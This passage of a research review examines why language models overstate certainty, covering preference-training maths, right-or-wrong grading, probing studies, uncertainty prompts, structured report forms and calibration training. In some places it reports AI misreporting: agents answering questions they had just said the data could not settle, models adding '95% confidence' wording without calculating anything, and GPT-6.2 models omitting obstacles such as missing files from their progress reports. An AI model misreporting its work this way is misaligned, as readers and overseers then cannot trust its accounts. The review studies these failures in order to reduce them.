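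The comparison covers all the training between the base model and the chatbot, so it can't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning. It also suggests that tuning is not the only source of overconfidence. When the researchers asked for a confidence percentage for every answer option, even the base models had calibration errors of 17 to 52 points, while the tuned versions had errors of 41 to 71 points in the chat format. Three of the four options are always wrong, so errors this large come mainly from too much confidence.

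*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to suspect preference training in particular. It concerns direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, the method reduces this penalty:

L = −log σ(β log(r(y₁)/r(y₂)))

Here y₁ is the answer that people preferred and y₂ is the one they rejected. The ratio r(y) is how likely the model is to write answer y now, divided by how likely it was before this training. β is a constant, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

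If z stands for everything inside the outer brackets, the penalty is 0.69 when z is 0, 0.13 when z is 2 and 0.02 when z is 4. The penalty never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart even after the model clearly favours the preferred one. If people judged the same pair many times and disagreed, the push would stop at a balance between their choices, but nothing in the formula stops it when each pair has only one judgement. The paper argues that this produces overly extreme probabilities.

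However, extreme probabilities are different from firm wording. If people preferred hedged answers, the same method would teach a model to hedge almost every time. Training could therefore turn a slight human dislike of hedges into a strong habit in the model, but only if people already have that dislike.

None of this research measured summaries. Belem and colleagues mention preference training as a possible cause of certainty inflation, but they tested only models that had already been tuned. Their results suggest that tuning doesn't always inflate certainty, since GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of findings more often than it raised it when rewriting them as news.

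### Grading that rewards guesses

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this teaches models to guess when they are unsure, because guessing raises scores and developers want high scores. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

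"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The incentive follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. Under the usual grading, answering earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 chosen by the tester. Answering then earns, on average:

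p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for no answer, and subtracts t/(1 − t) points for an error. A model with confidence p in its answer then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) if it answers, which is above zero when p > t. The best policy is therefore to answer only when confidence exceeds t. A tester who wants answers only above 50% confidence should subtract 1 point for an error, while a 75% threshold requires a penalty of 3 points and a 90% threshold requires 9. Usual grading has no penalty for errors, so t is zero and any confidence at all is enough to justify answering.

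Some reinforcement learning uses right-or-wrong grading as the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that this made calibration worse, and that calibration improved when the reward also included a Brier score for the model's stated confidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers. In both cases, changing the reward changed the behaviour, which is good evidence that grading matters.

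It is less clear whether right-or-wrong rewards create overconfidence or merely fail to remove it. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning with these rewards made models more accurate but left them overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning produced much better calibration. The paper's explanation is that the model's attempts already gave high probabilities to their final answers before training, so there were no well-calibrated attempts for the reward to favour.

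Telling models that wrong answers are penalized does not seem to make them more cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test in which 11 leading models were told the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed to decline, and instructed to maximize their expected score. They almost never declined, whatever the penalty. One of the three question sets was school arithmetic, where a strong model has little reason to decline, but the other two covered medicine and graduate-level science.

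Models do not always guess. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, tended to decline to answer when its confidence fell below about 39%, although it had not been given a threshold. By the formula above, that threshold would suit a penalty of about 0.6 points for an error. In the EarthRecord test of late 2026, several newer models declined nearly every question that the data could not answer, and some declined too often. Right-or-wrong grading may still encourage guessing, but developers can evidently overcome that tendency when declining is an explicit option.

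### From exam answers to summaries

The calculation also applies to a summary graded on whether its conclusion is right. In the example of the shop with two sign-up pages, 6 of 10 visitors signed up on version A and 4 of 10 on version B. With a uniform prior for both rates, there is an 80% chance that A is truly better. If a grader gives one point for naming the better version and nothing for "too few visitors to tell", then "A is better" earns 0.8 points on average. If the grader also deducted 9 points for an error, "A is better" would lose a point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), and "too few visitors to tell" would score higher, at zero.

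But a summary can also state that A *may* be better. A grader who checks only for the right answer would give this sentence the same point as "A is better". The medical benchmark by Polzak and colleagues grades this way. Right-or-wrong grading thus discourages a model from declining to draw a conclusion, but gives it no reason to remove a "may". If training does make models drop hedges, something else must be the cause, such as reward models that penalize hedges.

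Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and that a writer can also signal doubt by hedging, omitting details or asking a question. Their framework counts a long response as an error if it contains even one minor falsehood, but has no separate category for a true finding stated too firmly.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again argue that even before any grading, errors are unavoidable on facts that lack repeated support in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, for example, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This helps explain invented facts, but it has little to do with an overconfident summary of a table, where the model already has the figures.

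### Doubt that stays inside the model

A model may already distinguish strong evidence from weak but leave the difference out of its answer. If so, the strength of the evidence would be readable from the activity inside the network but missing from the output. The problem would then lie in how the model expresses itself, and a better prompt or a little training might solve it.

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested both conditions on 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each model read 20,611 medical claims whose evidence had been graded from "high" to "very low", and Tayebi Arasteh recorded the network's activity at the last word of each claim. A simple classifier learned to predict the grades from these recordings, then predicted them for new claims.

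The classifier had a median AUC of 0.72 across the models, so the recordings contained information about the grades, but the models' own ratings contained almost none. When asked directly for a grade, a typical model was right 22% of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the four grades at random. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.03 with the true grades, compared with 0.34 for the classifier's. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt hardly helped. These figures leave out six models that gave no usable ratings without examples.

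Further checks by Tayebi Arasteh cast doubt on whether the classifier had detected a sense of how strong the evidence was. A classifier that used only the words in each claim, without a language model, did better (AUC 0.79), and adding any model's recordings made its predictions worse. The strongest recordings came from the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which is odd if they reflect an understanding of evidence.

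The classifier also failed on unfamiliar material. When it was trained on claims from two of the three grading systems and tested on the third, its AUC fell to 0.52. On new medical topics the median AUC was 0.58, ranging from 0.39 for excessive alcohol use to 1.00 for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores were on topics whose claims all came from one source, so the classifier was probably detecting the source. Tayebi Arasteh also altered the network activity of six models in the direction associated with higher grades, but this changed the models' stated certainty no more than a random alteration did.

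The gap between the classifier's 47% accuracy and the 22% for the models' ratings is less impressive than it looks, and the correlations are a fairer comparison. Nearly half the test claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%. The classifier was also trained on more than 14,000 graded claims, while the models were given at most eight.

The grades are another problem. About 96% of the graded claims came from an automatically maintained database of trial reports, and their grades depended on how each trial's risk-of-bias score compared with the others. The models saw only a short statement of the trial's result, from which even an expert could hardly judge how well the trial was run. The models' poor ratings may therefore reflect information missing from the claims rather than information the models held back.

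There is better evidence of unexpressed doubt about exam answers, since Steyvers and colleagues found that little of the information in models' probabilities reached readers. But doubt about an exam answer is different from doubt about what a dataset supports. Models' internal confidence also has some effect on their behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* gave Gemma a confidence threshold for answering and found that its decisions to decline depended on both its confidence and the threshold. Gemma gave its confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

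Sometimes a model's own text includes the reason for doubt, as when Zhang and Li's agents reported that the data could not settle a question and then answered it. The agent that misread its own p-value in the shuffled data on affairs is a different case, because it printed the number but may not have treated it as a sign of weak evidence.

### Qualifications lost to length, or never supplied

Summaries leave words out, and a hedge or sample size is easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without it. Shortening explains only part of the overstatement, since models also overstated findings in rewrites of almost the same length. Belem and colleagues found that writing in the style of a news report increased expressed certainty even after they adjusted for length and similarity of meaning.

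Length limits probably do more to remove descriptions of a study's weaknesses than to remove a single "may". Changing "A may be better" to "A is better" saves only one word, while cutting a sentence that explains that the trial was small and had no control group saves much more space.

In other cases, the qualification was never in the input. Thelwall notes that copyright and paywalls can prevent a model from learning from the full text of a paper, leaving it with an abstract or a blog post. If the abstract states a finding more firmly than the discussion section does, a model can reproduce the abstract's certainty exactly and still mislead the reader. Thelwall calls this a weak form of hallucination, in which the model may state the fact correctly but misstate the strength of the evidence.

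A table can also leave out the sample size. If a model is given only the success rates of the three clinics, it can't tell that clinic A treated five people. It can't be expected to report the small sample, but it could ask for the number of cases or point out that the reliability of the ranking depends on it.

Missing information can't explain most of the errors in controlled experiments, because the researchers supplied that information. In Belem and colleagues' study, the hedge was in the sentence the models were rewriting. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models broadened conclusions even when summarizing full medical articles. Komarla gave GPT-5-mini the size of every group, and its reports still explained sample size poorly. Missing information may matter more in everyday use, where people often ask about research without attaching the papers. Comparing a model's summaries of the same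 papers with and without the full text would show how much it matters, but Thelwall did not make that comparison.

### Which causes compete and which combine

Some of these explanations rule each other out for any single summary. A model can't choose to leave out a sample size it never received. If the sample size was in the input, the model may have ignored it, misinterpreted it, or recognized that the sample was too small to support a firm claim but not said so in the summary. The model's written reasoning can help distinguish these cases, although it may not include everything the model took into account.

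Other causes can reinforce each other. Right-or-wrong grading discourages answers like "the data can't settle this", and preference training discourages words like "may", so an unhedged statement is the safest choice. Models learn firm phrases such as "Scientists have discovered" from news articles, and later training may make them use these phrases more often than journalists do. Under a tight word limit, a model that has learned to avoid hedges is likely to cut them first.

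Preference training is the best-supported of these causes for exam answers, because studies have found evidence for several steps of the process, including people's choices, reward models' scores and the finished chatbot's wording. But that evidence comes from different models and studies, and nobody has followed the whole process in one model. Preference training is only a plausible cause for summaries.

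If models inflate findings mainly because they copy the habits of their sources, a base model should already do this when it rewrites findings, whereas if preference training is mainly responsible, most of the inflation should appear after that stage. Researchers could test this by taking an open model with a released version from each stage and having every version rewrite the same hedged findings at a fixed length. The main difficulty is that base models follow instructions poorly, so the prompt would need to include a few example rewrites. Those examples would have to match the certainty of their originals, or the model might copy their bias.

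## Prompts and training meant to make models report uncertainty

People who want less overconfident summaries can change the prompt, the form of the answer or the figures they give the model, or they can train the model itself. Changing the prompt is easiest, but the results so far are mixed. Belem and colleagues reduced distortion by telling models to preserve the original level of certainty, while Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy led to broader conclusions.

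### Asking for intervals and p-values

A user could tell the model to report uncertainty. Venkata Manideep Patibandla, who developed the data analysis benchmark RealDataAgentBench, tested this in *I Prompted 5 Frontier LLMs to "Report Uncertainty"*, using five of the benchmark's hardest statistical tasks. The five models' average score for "statistical validity" was 0.28 with an ordinary prompt, 0.31 with an instruction to report confidence intervals and p-values, and 0.47 with a prompt that told them to act as a careful statistician and included guidelines.

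*Every LLM Has a Superpower and a Blind Spot* lists the four checks that make up the score: whether the output reports uncertainty, uses a suitable method, interprets the results correctly (with phrases such as "controlling for") and avoids language that suggests p-hacking. If the checks count equally, adding a proper interval where there was none should raise a score by up to 0.25, but the instruction raised the average by only 0.03. Patibandla reports that models often added phrases such as "with 95% confidence" without doing the calculation.

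Patibandla concludes that the models got better at sounding like statisticians but no better at statistics, and also maintains that the scoring checks for real evidence instead of keywords. It is hard to accept both claims, because if the scoring detects only real statistical work, the rise to 0.47 means that the work improved. At least two of the checks seem to depend partly on phrasing, so some of the gain could well come from vocabulary.

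Patibandla's data are also thin, covering only five tasks. Patibandla gives no intervals and does not name the models. Even if the careful-statistician prompt had raised the average on all five tasks, chance alone would produce five changes in the same direction one time in 16. If the gain varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for the average gain of 0.19 would run from −0.06 to 0.44. Using five models doesn't solve this problem, because they all worked on the same tasks.

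A model can also report a correct p-value for a misleading relationship. Patibandla's *I Built a Benchmark That Proves Most LLM Agents Are Statistically Blind* describes a sales-data task in which two quantities appear to rise together, but the relationship reverses after adjusting for a third. Most agents confidently reported the overall relationship. Asking them for its p-value would not have helped, since a misleading relationship can be highly significant.

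P-values are also hard to interpret when a model has searched for something to report. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, asked Claude whether a dataset contained any interesting patterns, then asked again in a new session and got a different but equally confident answer. In the second session, Claude reported that women averaged 12.4 leisure activities a month and men 5.8 (p = 0.0001), and that women used the internet more (p = 0.04). The internet result means little unless the reader knows how many comparisons Claude made, though the leisure result would still be significant after correcting for 100 comparisons. It would be more useful to ask the model for the number of comparisons as well as the p-values.

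### Asking for hedges that match the model's confidence

Other prompts try to make a model's wording reflect its internal confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested such prompts on 16 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They split each answer into claims and scored it like this:

F = 1 − average of |d − c|

Here d is how decisive a claim sounds, as rated by an LLM judge from 0 to 1, and c is the model's confidence in the claim. To estimate c, the researchers asked the model the same question another 20 times and calculated the share of answers that agreed with the claim. If a model writes that Obama was "possibly" born in 1961, the judge might rate the wording 0.5. If 18 of the 20 other answers agree, c is 0.9 and the score is 0.6, because the wording expresses less confidence than the model has. The judge's ratings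 correlated with people's ratings at about 0.67.

The final score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that states everything with complete certainty scores 0.5. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten sets of questions. When asked to express uncertainty, using the best of several wordings for each set, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62.

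Liu and colleagues then tried 12 more elaborate strategies on five models. Showing worked examples with reasoning helped most, raising the average score from 0.58 to 0.64. Giving the model a persona raised it only to 0.60. The role may therefore explain little of the gain Patibandla found, and the guidelines in the same prompt could have produced it instead. Bini and colleagues also found little benefit in asking models to think like a rational investor.

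The MetaFaith method uses one model to write instructions for another. The instructions describe the second model as good at judging when it is likely to be right, and give examples of hedges. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that kept the hedges but left out this description. The table shows scores on a set of trivia questions, with ranges where instructions written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet led to different results.

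| Model | Simple request to express uncertainty | With examples of hedges | With hedges and the description of self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. People comparing the answers preferred the MetaFaith version to the one from the simple request 83% of the time.

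A model could score well without its hedges showing readers which claims to doubt. If it gave every claim the same medium hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, its wording would be off by 0.5 for claims it was certain of, by nothing for claims it was half sure of, and by 0.25 on average. It would then score about 0.75, as high as any model in the table. The examples of hedges alone produced roughly half to three-quarters of each model's gain. This doesn't prove that the models hedged indiscriminately, but the scores aren't enough to rule it out. The human preferences are better evidence that the hedges were useful, although people can prefer an answer that doesn't help them decide.

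Prompts that ask for reflection don't always help. The Fact-and-Reflection prompt, which asks a model to recall relevant facts and think about them before giving its confidence, lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on the trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.21.

A bigger problem for summaries of data is that all these prompts aim to match the wording to the model's confidence instead of the strength of the evidence. Given the clinic table, a model might answer "A is best" 20 times out of 20. Its internal confidence by this measure would be 100%, so the most faithful wording would be firm, even though A treated only five people.

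### Whether different hedges mean different things

If a model uses "perhaps" consistently, even in its own way, readers could learn what the word means when that model writes it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 question sets. They asked the models to hedge when uncertain, using at most one hedge per sentence, and calculated each model's average confidence in the sentences containing each hedge.

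The averages for different hedges were close together. On a typical set of questions, their standard deviation was 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a mean of 80%, the averages would typically differ from it by about 13 points for GPT-5 and 6 for Gemini. The models' confidence in individual answers varied much more widely, so their hedges conveyed little of that variation.

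Most models ranked the hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but this was partly because Liu and Cohan counted having no hedge as one of the options. When they left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. It hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B. With most of these models, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence has a hedge but not much from which hedge it is.

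The same hedge also tended to go with lower confidence on question sets that were harder for a model. "Probably" might therefore indicate a different level of confidence in an answer about history than in one about medicine.

### What it costs to hedge everything

If a prompt makes a model hedge more, but not on the findings most likely to be wrong, the reader has to work out which findings to check. For example, a manager might receive a report with 20 findings. Four rest on thin data and each have a 50% chance of being wrong, while the other 16 each have a 2% chance. Checking a finding takes an hour, and acting on a wrong one wastes five hours.

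If every finding has the same hedge, the manager can't tell which four are weak. Checking all the findings would take 20 hours, while checking none would waste 11.6 hours on average, so the manager should check none. If only the four weak findings are hedged, the manager can check those in four hours and expect to lose another 1.6 hours to errors in the rest, for a total of 5.6 hours, about half as much. If a mistake wastes 20 hours instead of five, the manager should check all the findings when all are hedged, which takes 20 hours. Hedging only the weak ones reduces the total to 10.4 hours.

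A manager who knew these error rates would do no worse with the uniformly hedged report than with an unhedged one. Real readers often trust plain statements too much, so hedging everything can still help. Kim, Liao and colleagues found that hedges placed at random helped people catch wrong answers. Hedging everything does more harm when most findings are sound. For example, someone relying on Balani and Panda's harshest prompt might have rejected a treatment that worked.

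### Requiring particular facts

Instead of asking for caution, a user can ask for the facts that justify it. The following answers about the three clinics are invented illustrations, not outputs from a model. A plain request might produce this:

"Clinic A is the top performer with a 100% success rate, followed by clinic B (92%) and clinic C (90%)."

A request to be cautious might produce this:

"Clinic A appears to have the highest success rate, although these results may vary and should be interpreted with caution."

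The cautious version is an improvement, but it would read the same if clinic A had treated 5,000 people. The third request requires the number of cases, an interval, a conclusion and a statement of what would change it:

| Required field | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and cases | 5 of 5 | 46 of 50 | 450 of 500 |
| 95% interval | 57 to 100% | 81 to 97% | 87 to 92% |
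| Conclusion | Too few cases to rank | Not clearly different from C | Success rate close to 90% |
| What would change it | 24 more successes without a failure would suggest a rate above 90% | Several hundred more cases | Evidence that C accepts only easier cases |

This form makes it hard to leave out the number of cases. It also covers problems that an interval doesn't, such as differences between the clinics' patients. But a model could fill in the table correctly and still write "Clinic A is best" underneath. Rewolinski and colleagues' agent contradicted its own p-value in much the same way.

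The conclusion field should also explicitly allow "no verdict", since Zhang and Li's agents gave far fewer unsupported answers when they had that option. None of these experiments tested the full form shown here, so its benefits are a reasonable guess. A fair test would compare it with a plain request on the same tables, including some with large samples to check that the form doesn't weaken well-supported conclusions.

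### Computing the intervals first

A model can make mistakes when filling in a confidence interval, but ordinary software can calculate it reliably. The Wilson interval takes only a few lines of code, which can run before the model writes anything. Komarla's platform already works this way, though its reports still explained sample size poorly.

A model with correct figures may still describe them in unsuitable words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) asked nine models to describe simulated predictions about subjects such as floods, cancer and restaurants. Each prediction was a list of 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was.

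The researchers varied the likelihood and the number of imaginary cases (50 to 950) behind each prediction. They counted how often a stronger phrase went with a larger number, and reduced the score of any model that left some phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. Most models described nearly everything as "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain".

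Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then gave the models the most likely value and the number of imaginary cases directly. Scores did not improve, which suggests that the models had trouble putting the numbers into words, not just working them out.

The test probably underrates the models. When the researchers scored the uncertainty phrases against the spread of the probabilities instead of the number of cases, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. The predictions were all fairly precise. For an event with a probability near 45%, the standard deviation was about 7 percentage points with 50 imaginary cases and 1.6 points with 950. A model that never chose "completely uncertain" was therefore right to avoid it, but lost marks for this. The researchers accept that some of the models' restraint may have been appropriate. No prediction in the test rested on as little data as clinic A's record, so the test doesn't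 show how GPT-5.4 would describe five cases.

Code can also supply the wording when sampling error is the only issue. It could calculate an interval for the difference between two clinics and write "The data don't show which is better" whenever that interval includes zero. Combining the Wilson intervals for A and C gives a range from 34 points in C's favour to 13 in A's. For B and C, the range is from 9 points in C's favour to 8 in B's. The code would write the same sentence for both pairs, and a model could turn it into a ranking only if it were allowed to rewrite it.

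A rule like this can't detect that clinic C turns away difficult cases, or that two measures of success favour different clinics, but a model that reads the notes accompanying the data might. So it makes sense for code to handle the statement about sampling error and for the model to look for other problems.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can change what a model does without special instructions. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to give a confidence score with each answer. They asked each training question several times and measured how often the model repeated its most common answer. They then checked how often answers with that level of agreement were right and used this accuracy as the target confidence score. For example, if answers that a model repeated nine times out of ten were right only 60% of the time, it would learn to give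 them a confidence of about 0.6.

The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini. In the first three rows, it was trained on other questions from the same set. In the last three, it was trained on all three of those sets and tested on new subjects. Lower calibration errors and higher AUCs are better.

| Questions | Calibration error before, points | Calibration error after, points | AUC before | AUC after |
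|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 61 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 75 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 41 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 10 | 18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 23 | 18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 33 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The training removed most of the calibration error on familiar kinds of questions. The gains on new subjects were much smaller, and calibration on common misconceptions got worse. The model's answers were no more accurate after training, so the improvements came from better confidence scores.

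Steyvers and colleagues also trained a version on the raw level of agreement between the model's answers, without checking how often those answers were right. Its calibration error on academic questions was 31 points instead of 5, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. MetaFaith also measures confidence by agreement, so a model whose wording matched that confidence perfectly could still be badly overconfident.

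Training models to state their confidence in one answer did not make them better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and training on those choices did not improve their confidence scores. Training on both tasks improved the confidence scores on new subjects further, leaving calibration errors of 13 to 15 points for GPT-4.1-mini. But after training on both, Llama chose between questions slightly less well than when trained on those choices alone.

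If such similar tasks need separate training, there is little reason to expect a model trained on exam questions to write "probably" in the right places in a report on clinics. Training on reports would be safer, and simulated data make this possible because the trainer knows the true rates. Fisher-R1 learned from simulated datasets and Ibis0 from experiments with known results, but neither training method rewarded the wording of a report.

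One way to do that would be to have a judge read each report and estimate how confident a reader would be that clinic A is better than clinic C. The trainer could then score this estimate against the simulated truth with the Brier score, where lower is better. Under the uniform prior, clinic A's five successes give it a 47% chance of being better than C. If "A is better" leaves the reader 95% sure, its expected score is 0.48. If "five cases are too few to tell" leaves the reader 50% sure, its expected score is 0.25. With much more data, the firm sentence would usually score better, so a model could not do well by hedging everything. The judge would have to interpret hedges as people do, which is the method's weak point because people often disagree about them.

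### What developers ask of their own models

Developers also publish standards for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. An early version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, included "Express uncertainty" in a list of default behaviours. The list also included an instruction to be "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", which can conflict with expressing uncertainty because caveats add length. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganized the document in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and retired much of its detailed style guidance.

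A developer that sets a standard for its models also has to test whether they meet it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that people who delegate work to a model need truthful reports on its progress. It reports that Astra deceived users much less than GPT-5.6 Sol did and made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities. It also notes that its measure of deception covers only one part of honesty. A model can leave out doubt without meaning to deceive, so these results don't show whether Astra's summaries of thin data express enough doubt.

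OpenAI's tests of its next models were more relevant to missing caveats. In November 2026, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions.

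The result is encouraging for people who rely on prompts, because a recent model's reports improved without retraining. But a missing file is easier to notice than a small sample, and a model told to mention obstacles may still not say that five cases are too few. Leaving out either problem can mislead readers in the same way. If clinic B's file failed to load and an agent ranked only A and C, readers could not tell from the intervals for A and C that B was missing, however carefully the agent had calculated them.
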